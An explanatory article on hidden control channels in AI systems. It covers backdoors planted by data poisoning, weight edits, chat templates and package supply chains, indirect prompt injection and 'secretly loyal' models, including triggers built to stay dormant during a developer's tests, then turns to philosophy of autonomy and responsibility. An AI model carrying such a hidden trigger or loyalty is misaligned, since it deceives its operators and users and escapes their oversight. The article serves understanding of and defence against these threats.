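# Hidden remote-control channels in AI systems

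## What a hidden control channel is

A hidden control channel is an undisclosed way to direct or override an AI system. Anyone who holds the key, such as a password or login credentials, can make the system act without its owners or users knowing. The best-studied kind is the backdoor, which someone builds into a model or its software and which stays inactive until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, activates it. Security researchers have long found backdoors in routers, cameras and other devices. Backdoors in AI systems matter more as these systems come to work as agents, which choose and carry out actions toward a goal, such as running commands or sending messages. Anyone who takes over an agent also gains whatever access its owner has given it.

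Quantic Dream's 2018 video game *Detroit: Become Human* contains a complete fictional example. In 2038, the company CyberLife sends an android, Connor, to help the Detroit police hunt "deviants", androids that have broken with their programming. Connor answers to Amanda, an AI program that can pull him into a simulated garden at any moment. According to the Detroit: Become Human Wiki, Amanda or CyberLife may also control him remotely. Depending on the player's choices, Connor can become a deviant and join an uprising led by another android, Markus. If the uprising succeeds and both androids survive, Amanda calls Connor back to the garden, tells him that CyberLife had planned his defection, and keeps him there while his body prepares to shoot Markus.

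Connor's one way out is an exit built into the first version of the garden by Elijah Kamski, the scientist who founded CyberLife and left it in 2028. The Detroit: Become Human Wiki quotes Kamski's parting line to Connor: "I always leave an emergency exit in my programs." According to Gamer Guides' *Chapter 31 Battle for Detroit Connor*, the exit is a console near a tree between two lamps. Reaching it ends the takeover, but if the player gives in, Connor kills Markus. TheGamer describes the same takeover in another branch of the plot, where Connor has remained an obedient machine but decides to spare Markus, so the channel works even if Connor hasn't rebelled.

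In this example, the installer, the party that builds the channel, is Kamski, who designed both Amanda and the garden. The key holder is CyberLife, which kept using them after he left; a channel can outlast its installer and pass to someone else. The trigger is Amanda's recall of Connor at the end of the uprising. The payload, what the system does once the channel is active, is the shot at Markus. A channel is always concealed from someone in particular. Connor has been meeting Amanda since early in his investigation, but the rebels beside him don't know she exists. A failsafe, which may be missing, is a disclosed way to stop or recover a system even after someone has taken over its other controls. Kamski's exit serves Connor as one only because Kamski chose to mention it.

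In one respect the game is kinder than reality. Connor's mind stays intact in the garden while something else moves his body, so he notices the takeover and can fight it. A backdoored language model has no such displaced self. One network produces both the ordinary behaviour and the payload, and it falls to the owner to notice the difference. (Whether Connor was acting autonomously beforehand, with the channel in place but unused, is a separate question, on which philosophers have imagined cases of much the same shape.)

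Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, analyse conventional software and devices in similar terms. They divide a backdoor into four components: an input source that supplies the signal, a trigger, a payload, and a privileged state that the attacker reaches. One of their simplest examples is a login routine that accepts either the correct password or one fixed secret string. The check against that string is the trigger, the payload is just a jump past the ordinary password check, and the privileged state is a logged-in session. In an agent, the input source can be anything the agent reads, including a web page, a file name or the date. The privileged state is easier to reach because the owner has already given the agent access to files, accounts or a command line, so the payload only has to turn that access to another purpose.

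A trigger can also be a feature of the model's ordinary input rather than a password, in which case the key holder never has to send anything. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding agent that inserts exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of American software, such as naming styles peculiar to US federal contractors. They also describe a trigger with two conditions, such as an American codebase and the name of one company, which keeps the backdoor inactive while the developer tests the model in its own laboratory.

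### How a language-model agent is made and run

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text one token (roughly, a word fragment) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes how LLMs are usually produced.

The developer starts with pretraining, which means collecting a huge amount of text, much of it from the public internet, and adjusting the network's weights step by step so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful. The developer then fine-tunes it on smaller, more carefully made datasets. Typically the model first learns from written examples of good answers. People then compare several of its answers, a second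 model learns from those comparisons to score answers as people would, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights toward answers that score well. Developers also train agents to use tools, often on tasks where a program can check the result. Finally, the developer either publishes the weights for download or keeps them on its own servers and sells access.

Someone, often a different company, then builds software around the model. The software combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any relevant documents into one text and passes it to the model. If the model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or send a message, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and passes everything back. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. The model only produces text, and the software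 turns that text into actions, sometimes without a human checking it first.

Two features of this process help someone install a hidden channel. First, as NIST points out, different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application, so an agent's owner may have seen none of the earlier steps. Second, a model's behaviour comes from patterns in its data rather than from code that a programmer can read line by line. Banerjee and Aarne observe that tampering with a model through its data leaves no altered line of code for a security tool to flag.

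### Where a channel can sit

Planting training data that teaches a model a hidden behaviour is called poisoning. An attacker can do this without access to the developer's computers by publishing text on the public internet. NIST describes a practical method. Publishers of training sets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Later training does not necessarily remove the hidden behaviour. In the experiments in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted at the first stage of an agent's training survived every later stage.

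An attacker who can edit a model's finished weights does not need to tamper with its training data. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) assumes an attacker who edits the weights before deployment and has no control over the machines on which the model later runs. The edit weakens the model's safety behaviour when the trigger appears but preserves its ordinary usefulness. The altered files can spread through model hubs, the public sites where developers share models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that standard functional testing misses such backdoors because a test suite is unlikely to contain the rare input that activates them.

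A hidden control channel can also be placed in the code that defines and trains the network. NIST lists control of source code, including the random number generator and third-party libraries, among the capabilities an attacker may have. It considers this a particular concern when a developer outsources training.

A hidden control channel can also be in the software around the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) places the backdoor in the chat template, a small piece of code that arranges the system prompt and messages into the format the model expects. Inspecting the weights would not reveal this backdoor, because it isn't in them. Agent software also relies on dozens of packages that other people maintain. According to the same survey of agent security, an attacker can publish a malicious package under a slightly misspelt name, take over a maintainer's account, or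 slip harmful code into an update of a legitimate package.

Whoever controls an update service can install a channel after all inspections are finished. Thomas and Francillon report that device manufacturers have explained some backdoors as ways of changing a product's configuration without asking the user. Channels can also exist in hardware. Thomas and Francillon cite researchers who modified a hard drive's firmware so that an outsider could secretly recover the data written to it, which could include an AI agent's weights and logs.

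A backdoor's location determines what has to be replaced to remove it. Switching to a different model removes a backdoor in the weights but not one in an agent's software packages, and reinstalling all the software from clean copies leaves a backdoor in the weights in place.

### Overrides, flaws and smuggled instructions

Many systems have controls that are not hidden channels, such as a documented administrator account, a stop button, or another disclosed override. Thomas and Francillon distinguish disclosed controls, backdoors, and accidental security flaws by comparing what the developer built, what the system actually contains, and what the user expects. A disclosed control is built by the developer and expected by the user. A backdoor is also built by the developer, but the user does not expect it. An accidental flaw is present in the system without the developer or the user knowing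 about it.

The difference between a backdoor and a flaw is therefore intent, which the code may not reveal. A missing length check that lets an attacker overwrite memory looks the same whether a programmer forgot it or left it out on purpose. Thomas and Francillon call the suspicious cases deniable backdoors and suggest looking for evidence elsewhere, such as in the version history, which records who made a change and when. However, all eleven real backdoors they analyzed used explicit code, such as a comparison with a fixed string, and were not deniable. Intent is harder to establish in neural networks. A trained model contains no explicit comparison, and an odd response to an odd phrase might come from poisoned data or from an accident in ordinary data. Evidence of intent then has to come from records of where the data came from and who had access to the training run.

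An attacker can also hide a command in a web page or document that an agent reads, and the model then treats the command as though its user had given it. NIST classifies this as indirect prompt injection and attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. Unlike a backdoor, this attack doesn't require anyone to tamper with the model beforehand, and the same text may work on models from several developers. A backdoor trigger affects only the system that somebody has prepared for it, and to any other reader it can look like an ordinary phrase or file path. One attack can use both methods, because a web page is also a convenient place to put a trigger.

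A company that runs a model on its own servers is a special case because it needs no backdoor to change what the model does. It can replace the weights, rewrite its standing instructions to the model or add a filter in an ordinary update. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 essay, describes frontier models as never really finished with training, because their developers keep updating them throughout deployment. Customers know that the provider has this power, so it is disclosed, even if they do not hear about every use of it.

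A backdoor would still give a provider added control once it has published the weights, because it cannot update copies on other people's machines. An executive or engineer who could not openly order a change might also want to make one without colleagues noticing. The essay counts AI company leaders among the most likely installers because they have access to the training infrastructure. Constant updating is a problem for such insiders too, since later training by unsuspecting colleagues may erase the backdoor.

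### From a fixed trigger to a secret loyalty

The simplest design is a password that unlocks one command. An installer might instead want a model that works on somebody's behalf and decides how to do so. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Disclosure matters here too, because critics, customers and regulators can respond if a developer's published rules tell a model to favour the developer. Kwon and colleagues therefore set such overt loyalties aside.

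Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* briefly summarises a classification of secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger the attacker defines to a model that continuously assesses its situation. Action-space breadth ranges from one action specified in advance to whatever the model judges best in context. Combining the extremes of each dimension gives four cases, illustrated here with a coding agent.

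| | Action fixed in advance | Action left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed trigger** | A certain string in a file makes the agent run one particular command. | A password makes the agent start serving the principal by whatever means its current task offers. |
| **Model judges when to act** | The agent inserts one particular flaw whenever it judges that the principal's rival will use the code. | The agent looks for openings in every task and chooses both the moment and the means. |

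The endings of *Detroit* range from a single controlled act to continuing control. In the podium scene, Connor is recalled once and fires one shot. But if Markus has died earlier, Connor can become the androids' leader, and if he then fails to escape the garden, he keeps leading them while secretly obeying CyberLife.

Most research so far falls near the top left of the table. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports the first secretly loyal models that researchers built on purpose, in three sizes. These models favour their principal only under specific conditions. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a model at the opposite corner, which always pursues a hidden goal, needs no password, and may also try to pass its loyalty on to other powerful AI systems.

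Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to produce such a model. Some argue that a large model already contains information about what a given government wants and how a covert sympathiser behaves, so training only has to connect this information to the model's own behaviour. Others reply that a model can have this information without being disposed to act on it in unfamiliar situations. Training a model to link one trigger to one action takes little data, but instilling a general aim may take much more. Training could also change the model's behaviour more broadly than the attacker intended. The essay on secretly loyal AIs gives the example of an attacker who wants subtle help for Kim Jong Un on Korean questions but ends up with a model that praises authoritarian governments everywhere, which would expose the loyalty. The essay reports little sign of this problem in experiments to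 date, though those experiments instilled narrow loyalties or a general fondness for some country and did not produce a model that plans. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that current models still lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker, but expected that this might soon change.

A loyalty with no trigger also fits the idea of a channel only loosely, because the principal may never send the model a message. It belongs with the others because the installer has still given an outside party undisclosed influence over what the system does. Systematic political bias gives no particular party such influence. Banerjee and Aarne rank it as the mildest form of subversion because ordinary evaluations can reveal it.

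Intent is as hard to establish here as it is with software flaws. Kwon and colleagues point to a case from July 2025, in which Grok 4, a deployed frontier model, consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company xAI, which developed the model, described the behaviour as unintended. If that is true, nobody deliberately trained a secret loyalty into Grok 4, but a user could not have told from the answers whether the behaviour was deliberate.

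### Measuring attacks and detectors

Two numbers recur in the experimental work. The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the system carries out the payload. If an agent carries out the payload on 150 of 200 prompts that contain the trigger, the attack success rate is 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags. A detector that flags 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts has a false positive rate of 2%.

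Neither figure means much without the number of attempts. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the most lightly poisoned model, which was trained only once. If each attempt were independent, a key holder who could try 100 times would still have about a three-in-four chance of succeeding at least once. High volume also makes the defender's job harder. A detector with a 2% false positive rate, watching an agent that handles 50,000 harmless requests a day, raises 1,000 false alarms daily. If a real attack comes once a month, the defender has to find it among about 30,000 false alarms.

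## Thought experiments on an override that is never used

A hidden control channel does nothing most of the time. Its key holder may wait years for a reason to use it, lose interest, or die without sharing the password. If the channel is never used, the agent spends its whole working life doing what it would have done anyway. Connor is in this position in *Detroit* until Amanda recalls him. Philosophers have worked for decades on the question of whether such an agent acts autonomously, mostly using human examples, and two of their best-known answers seem to contradict each other.

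### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers and philosophers use the word "autonomy" differently. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, explain that in robotics an agent is autonomous if it can perceive its surroundings, learn from experience and act independently of an outside operator. This is operational autonomy, the ability to act without continuous human direction, and an idle channel does not reduce it. Even while the key holder is using the channel, the robot may keep much of its operational autonomy, because the key holder can set a new goal and let the robot work out the steps.

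In the philosophical sense, autonomy is self-government, or acting on values and decisions that are one's own. Hakli and Mäkelä quote Gerald Dworkin, who describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's desires and either identify with them or change them in light of higher-order values. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes, and manages to stop wanting them, exercises this capacity. They also cite Joel Feinberg, who identified four meanings of the word: the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, and the sovereign authority to govern oneself.

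An override channel that nobody uses doesn't take away an AI system's capacity to govern itself, or the condition of actually doing so, but it does take away the system's authority over itself. Similarly, a colony whose governor may veto any law but has never vetoed one isn't sovereign, even though the colonists write all their own laws.

It is doubtful whether any present robot governs itself in Dworkin's sense. Hakli and Mäkelä expect most roboticists to grant robots beliefs, desires and intentions, but regard the capacity to deliberate and set goals as more debatable. The thought experiments are still useful if we grant the robot whatever self-government requires and ask what the channel takes away. (Whether it matters that an engineer gave the robot its values in the first place is a separate argument.)

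### What it takes to control something

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will. Gentry (2020), in *Extended Control Systems*, quotes the definition from the 2015 edition: A controls B if and only if A can put B into "whichever of B's normal range of states" A wants it to be in. If A wants B in a state that B could be in, but has no way of putting it there, then to that extent A does not control B. Gentry interprets wanting as having a goal, so a camera's autofocus system counts as controlling the lenses.

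The definition requires that A can drive B, but not that A has ever done so. A key holder who could send a robot into any room of a house therefore controls it even on days when they send no signal.

In *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1989) complained that Dennett never got concrete enough about what "can" means. He offered an example with finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states according to the signals they receive. In his example, one machine, automaton 1, is able to bring another, automaton 3, into state 7 by a set time, but will not do so. This means that some sequence of signals from automaton 1 would put automaton 3 in that state in time, but the sequence it actually sends does not. To check, an experimenter would disconnect automaton 1, send other signals down its output lines, and see which state automaton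 3 reaches. With a hidden channel, the key holder corresponds to automaton 1 and the payload to state 7, but the owner can't run the test without knowing that the line exists.

Dennett (2019) also distinguishes control from causation in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*. A gunner causes a shell's flight but can't steer it after firing, whereas someone flying a model plane by radio control keeps steering until it lands. *Autonomy, freedom and control*, an essay that builds on Dennett's lecture, applies the idea to two drones. An outside operator determines what one drone does, while the other's onboard circuits determine its actions, at least to some extent. For Dennett, free will is a powerful form of this second arrangement, self-control, and doesn't depend on whether the universe is deterministic.

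A drone with an unused channel fits both descriptions, because it steers itself and somebody else could steer it. The two are compatible. In one of Gentry's examples, a photographer controls the autofocus system, which controls the lenses. But Dennett also calls self-control vulnerable. He agrees with Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings, and adds that loving them involves protecting them from people who would turn you into a puppet. A drone cannot protect a channel it doesn't know it has. By Dennett's standards, then, the drone has self-control but could easily lose it.

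### Frankfurt's case

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Almost every philosopher then accepted this principle. Before giving his counterexample, Frankfurt described three men, each of whom decides to do something and then receives a terrible threat demanding that he do it.

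Jones₁ never changes his mind whatever the cost, so the threat has no effect on him. Jones₂ panics, forgets his own decision and acts from terror alone. Jones₃ would have given in to the threat if he had needed to, but he acts on his earlier decision and the threat plays no part. Frankfurt considers Jones₃ exactly as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. A critic could reply that Jones₃ was still able to defy the threat and take the punishment, so he did have an alternative. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with something that nobody could defy:

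1. Black wants Jones₄ to perform a certain action but would rather not show his hand.
2. Black waits until Jones₄ is about to make up his mind. Black is an excellent judge of such things. Perhaps Jones₄'s face always twitches when he is about to choose one option and never when he is about to choose the other.
3. If Black sees that Jones₄ is going to decide on something else, he will step in with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain, and Jones₄ will decide as Black wishes.
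4. Jones₄ decides on the action for reasons of his own. Black does nothing.

Jones₄ could not have done otherwise, since every possible course of events led to the same act. Yet he seems to deserve the same praise or blame as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt argues that removing Black from the story would not change what happened or why, and a fact that doesn't help explain why someone acted can't excuse the act. People accept "I couldn't help it" as an excuse only because they take it to explain the act. Frankfurt proposed a narrower principle, on which a person is not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

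In a footnote, Frankfurt allows readers to replace Black with a machine programmed to do the same job, which makes the case very similar to an override in an AI system. John Fischer's later version, which *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense* (2012) examines, is even closer. In it, Black is a neurosurgeon who hopes the Democrats will win the White House, and he has put a chip in Jones's brain that will take over if Jones shows any inclination to vote the other way.

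The case is a problem for one natural test of control. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes an account in which a mental state controls an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would also have acted with it in other similar circumstances. Jones₄'s decision fails this test, because Black would have brought about the same act without it. Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead look at the mechanism that actually produced the act, and ask how it would have responded to different reasons without Black. This works well enough for an override in a separate piece of software, which an engineer can delete before running the robot again. It is much less clear how to apply it to a backdoor in a model's weights, because there may be no separate part to remove.

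### The dilemma defence

Critics of Frankfurt have concentrated on the twitch, which gives Black the early sign he needs of what Jones₄ is about to decide. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a common response, the "flicker of freedom", which holds that Jones₄ could have avoided giving the sign that sets off the device, so he still has a slight alternative. Frankfurt's defenders usually answer that an involuntary twitch is too slight to make anyone responsible.

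David Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet developed a more damaging objection, now known as the dilemma defence. According to Cain (2014), philosophers generally regard it as the most pressing difficulty for cases that rely on a prior sign. The objection concerns how tightly the sign is connected to the decision.

If the sign guarantees the decision, then earlier causes had settled what Jones₄ would do before he did it. People who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones₄ was responsible, and Frankfurt can't simply assume they are wrong. If the sign only makes the decision likely, then Jones₄ could still have changed his mind after Black saw the sign and relaxed. He had a real alternative, so the case is no longer a counterexample to the principle.

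In his reply, Fischer accepts the deterministic version of the story and doesn't assume that Jones₄ is responsible. He argues that if Jones₄ is not responsible, Black's presence can't be the reason, even though it removes the alternatives. Any threat determinism poses to responsibility must therefore come from something other than the lack of alternatives. *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense* rejects this reply and maintains that the dilemma still succeeds.

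Derk Pereboom tried to build a case that doesn't need determinism. A man is thinking of cheating on his taxes. He could decide against it only if he first paid more attention to the moral reasons, and a device will force him to cheat if he does. He never pays that much attention, and he cheats without the device's intervention. The sign that would trigger the device is a step the man would have to take before deciding to be honest, so it doesn't need to guarantee any decision. Taking that step wouldn't have kept him honest either, since the device would then have made him cheat. Lockie (2014) argues in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases* that Pereboom's cases fail too. By contrast, Loutensock objects in *Ginet's Argument Against Frankfurt Cases* that Ginet assumes the principle in dispute by making Jones's having been able to prevent the sign a condition of his responsibility.

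The dispute is still open for human beings, but it matters less for robots. If a robot's software always gives the same output for the same weights, inputs and random seed, a digital Black could run a copy of the robot a moment ahead of the original and see what it will decide. In this deterministic version of the story, someone who thinks determinism excludes responsibility will say that the robot was never responsible, with or without Black, while someone who disagrees can accept Frankfurt's verdict. If the robot's choices depend on true randomness instead, Black's prediction will sometimes fail and the robot keeps its alternatives. The unused override doesn't take away the robot's responsibility in any of these cases.

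### The slave with a kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's account of unused power in political theory depends on a contrast between two views of freedom, which Maas (2025) sets out in *Freedom in the Digital Age*. On the more common liberal view, people are free when nobody interferes with them. On the republican view, which Pettit did much to revive with *Republicanism* (1997), they are free only if they would control any potential interference. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is therefore free on the liberal view but not on the republican one, because he can do as he likes only while the master lets him. Republicans call this condition domination, which Maas defines as subjection to an arbitrary and uncontrolled power.

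A liberal might say that the slave is free to the extent that the master is unlikely to interfere. Pettit answers that a slave could then win his freedom by flattering the master until the orders stopped. He finds this absurd, because having to flatter someone to be left alone is a good sign that you aren't free.

An obvious objection is that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. Your neighbour could break into your house tonight, and any dozen strangers in the street could join forces against you. Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who could subdue an entire village but hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks it is wrong to call the villagers unfree when the giant is so unlikely to trouble them.

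Pettit replies by narrowing which possibilities count. The power has to be more or less ready for use, so a crowd of strangers with no plan or leader doesn't have it yet. The holder must also be able to use it at will and with impunity. Your neighbour is physically able to break in, but the police and the courts would punish him, and you share control of the law they enforce. The slave's master has nothing similar to fear. On this reasoning the giant dominates the village, since only his temperament protects it.

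Pettit still has to answer the difficult question of how much protection is enough, since no legal system catches every burglar. Hidden channels are an easier case for him than neighbours are, because the key holder is a definite party, the key works today, and secrecy makes punishment unlikely.

### One robot with an unused channel

Imagine a care robot that lives with an elderly woman. An engineer at the manufacturer has kept a hidden login to it and a program that monitors its decisions. One night the woman falls and the robot calls an ambulance. The engineer's program would have forced the call if the robot had been about to leave her on the floor, but the program never intervened.

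On Frankfurt's account, the call was the robot's own act, because the robot would have made the same call for the same reasons without the engineer's program. An ordinary backdoor that waits for a password doesn't monitor what the robot is about to decide, so the robot keeps its alternatives as long as nobody sends the password. In that case we don't need Frankfurt's argument to call its act its own.

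Pettit's account concerns the robot's standing, which is not secure because the engineer could make the robot unlock the front door tomorrow. The engineer may have behaved perfectly for ten years, but that doesn't make the robot's standing secure, just as a master's good behavior doesn't secure a slave's.

These verdicts are compatible because they answer different questions. Frankfurt asks where one event, the call, came from, while Pettit asks about a relationship that lasts as long as the login works. Frankfurt never suggested that Jones₄ was safe from Black, and he writes that what action Jones₄ performs "is not up to him". Pettit need not deny that a poem written by a slave is the slave's own work. A manufacturer who tells customers that the robot acts on its own could be right about everything it has done so far, but the customers would still not know who can direct it tomorrow.

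Republicans regard domination as a wrong done to a person, so it is less obvious that a robot can be a victim of it. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) argues that control over AI systems that are purely tools is typically good. But he thinks that wanting complete control over a robot becomes more problematic, at least symbolically, the more the robot resembles a human being, because it is wrong to want complete control over another person. If the care robot is only a tool, its insecure standing matters mainly because of the woman who depends on the robot.

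### The user's position

She has a strong complaint of her own. She decides who comes into her house, when the lights go off and whom to telephone, and she tells the robot to carry out her decisions. Anyone who can override the robot can interfere with any of them without going near her.

Maas argues that the people who develop and deploy AI systems already dominate the people who use them. Developers make decisions that affect users, the technology's opacity leaves gaps in accountability, and wider social structures make it hard for users to contest what developers do. A hidden channel makes this worse, because the woman can't contest a power she has never heard of. The key holder may not be the company at all, in which case her contract with the company is little help. The key can also pass to someone else. Maas cites Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who compare the power of the large technology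 companies to a loaded gun lying on a table, where the wrong person might pick it up. A password is easier to take than a gun, and its owner may never notice the theft.

Is she in control of the robot? *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Nobody's control is absolute, so a small chance of failure doesn't count against her. The robot has done everything she asked, so judged by results she is doing very well.

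Nyholm divides control into several dimensions, including whether a thing follows your wishes, how well you understand it, and whether you can monitor it, intervene or stop it. He also calls control more robust when it holds across a wider range of circumstances. The robot follows the woman's wishes perfectly, but she doesn't understand an important fact about how it works, and she can stop it only if the engineer lets her. An ordinary breakdown could also take away her control, but it would happen at random, while the engineer could choose to override her when it would hurt her most.

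### What disclosure changes

If the manufacturer tells everyone about the login, the robot's acts could become less its own. An unused override can influence the robot only if the robot knows about it, because it can then work as a threat. If the robot learns that the engineer will override any refusal, it may stop refusing. It would then resemble Jones₂, acting because of an override that is still never used. Or it may carry on for its own reasons, like Jones₃. An observer would struggle to tell which had happened, and Frankfurt concedes that in a case like Jones₃'s it would be very difficult for anyone to know.

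Disclosure by itself does not end domination either, since slaves generally know that they have masters. In one way the woman was better off not knowing, because she had no reason to flatter the engineer or worry about his moods. But she also had no way to defend herself. *Autonomy, freedom and control* illustrates this with flies, which easily dodge a swatting hand but fly straight into a Venus flytrap. Once the woman knows about the login, she can disconnect the robot from her door locks, buy a different robot, or demand that the manufacturer remove the login.

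Whether a known override dominates her depends on who controls it. *Autonomy, freedom and control* uses the example of Odysseus, who has himself bound to the mast of his ship so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He gives up some freedom to keep his autonomy. When he begs his crew to untie him, they refuse, because he ordered them to earlier. On the republican view that Maas describes, interference under a person's own control leaves that person free. An emergency stop that the woman controls would pass this test, as would one that her doctor holds on terms she has agreed to and can revoke. A sentence on page 40 of the terms of service, stating that the manufacturer may take over the robot at any time, would disclose the channel but would not reduce the engineer's power.

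## Thought experiments on implanted aims and responsibility

The engineer with a hidden login to the care robot could use the login in two ways. He could log in whenever he wants something done and steer the robot himself, for example to make it open the front door to a burglar. Or he could log in once and give the robot a new aim, such as getting the woman to leave her money to his company. The robot would then raise the subject at good moments, drop it at bad ones and think up its own arguments, without any further signal from him.

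Steering looks like the ordinary use of a tool, as when a burglar hooks a key through a letterbox with a bent wire. The wire has no aims to consider. An implanted aim is harder to judge because the robot is now doing what it wants to do. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* uses Robert Kane's term for this, "covert non-constraining control", in which the victims do what they want but someone else has arranged for them to want it.

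### Steering an agent directly

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, explains why a steered act is no longer the agent's own. On the standard theory of action, you do something intentionally only if your own beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson showed why "in the right way" is needed with the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the man to fall, but he didn't let go on purpose.

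An intention also causes a movement in the wrong way if it does so through somebody else's decision. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and produces exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's arm goes up when he intends it to, but only because the neurophysiologist chooses to produce the impulses. Buckareff concludes that the man isn't raising his arm intentionally, even if the neurophysiologist always makes that choice. A device could take the neurophysiologist's place, since it would carry out its designer's intentions. A backdoor in an agent's software could play the same role by intercepting the model's tool calls and passing on only those that suit the installer.

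A key holder often does less than this. He may send only a goal, such as opening the front door, and let the robot plan the steps. The robot is then more like a subordinate following orders than a bent wire. If the order appears to come from the woman, the robot is like a subordinate who has been deceived.

### Ann and Beth

The American philosopher Alfred Mele devised the best-known case of implanted values, which Hakli and Mäkelä quote at length. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. He fails to persuade her, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Neither woman knows about this. Beth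 now works as hard as Ann and loves it, and she approves of her new life completely when she reflects on it.

Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the two are psychologically alike in every relevant respect, the difference must lie in how they acquired their values. Dworkin's test of reflecting on one's desires can't distinguish them, because Beth judges her new values by standards that the brainwashers also gave her.

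Frankfurt disagreed. He held that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way", provided that the desire fits reasonably well with the rest of his psychology. Mele later challenged this view further with a case about murder. Chuck has deliberately trained himself to enjoy killing. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists give her Chuck's values while she sleeps, and the next day she kills her neighbour. Many people who blame Chuck for killing won't blame Sally.

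Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates his condition. An agent is not responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

1. For years, the agent's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The agent was responsible for having those values.
3. Manipulators recently and suddenly transformed the values without the agent's consent, and the agent isn't to blame for the manipulation.
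4. As a result, the agent either can't bring itself to refrain, or could refrain only because of other values that the manipulators supplied.

This condition excuses agents with the wrong kind of history, but it doesn't require an agent to have a history. Mele discusses "instant agents", who come into existence fully formed. In one example, scientists keep a cloned body unconscious for years, then give it a complete adult psychology, including false memories. The clone lives for one minute. Mele takes no position on whether it is responsible for what it decides in that minute.

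A newly trained model is more like the clone than like Beth, because it had no earlier values to erase. On Mele's account, the timing of the installation therefore matters. Someone who poisons the pretraining data helps to create a new agent, whereas someone who retrains a care robot after ten years of service overwrites an existing one.

The robot might have an excuse even if it had never been responsible for its old values. Mele imagines a kind little boy, Mickey, who has not yet been responsible for anything. Manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a rascal, and in the morning he is gleefully unkind. Mickey doesn't meet Mele's four conditions, but Mele still thinks it would be unfair to blame him. Mickey had learned from the consequences of his behaviour, so he had some influence over his old values. Without the manipulators, he would almost certainly have been kind.

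### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom thinks the timing makes no difference. In his four-case argument, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. Each time he wants to do it, approves of wanting to, and is able to respond to reasons, so he meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. (Compatibilists believe that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do.) Only the origin of his selfishness changes:

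1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum begins to deliberate. This makes his reasoning so selfish that he is certain to decide on murder.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and this now leads him to murder.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to be selfish, with the same result.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and his selfish reasons cause him to murder White.

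Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no change from one case to the next is enough to make Plum responsible. Whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the murder seems irrelevant. So the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either. Pereboom's explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in every case. If he is right, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for their decisions.

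De Marco and Cyr sort the compatibilist replies into two groups. "Soft-line" replies accept that the manipulated Plum is not responsible but look for a difference between him and an ordinary person. Buckareff points to the button. He thinks it makes the neuroscientists' intentions part of what causes the decision to murder, so Plum isn't acting intentionally at all. This argument is less convincing for Plum than for Peacocke's man, because the neuroscientists press the button once and then let Plum reason for himself.

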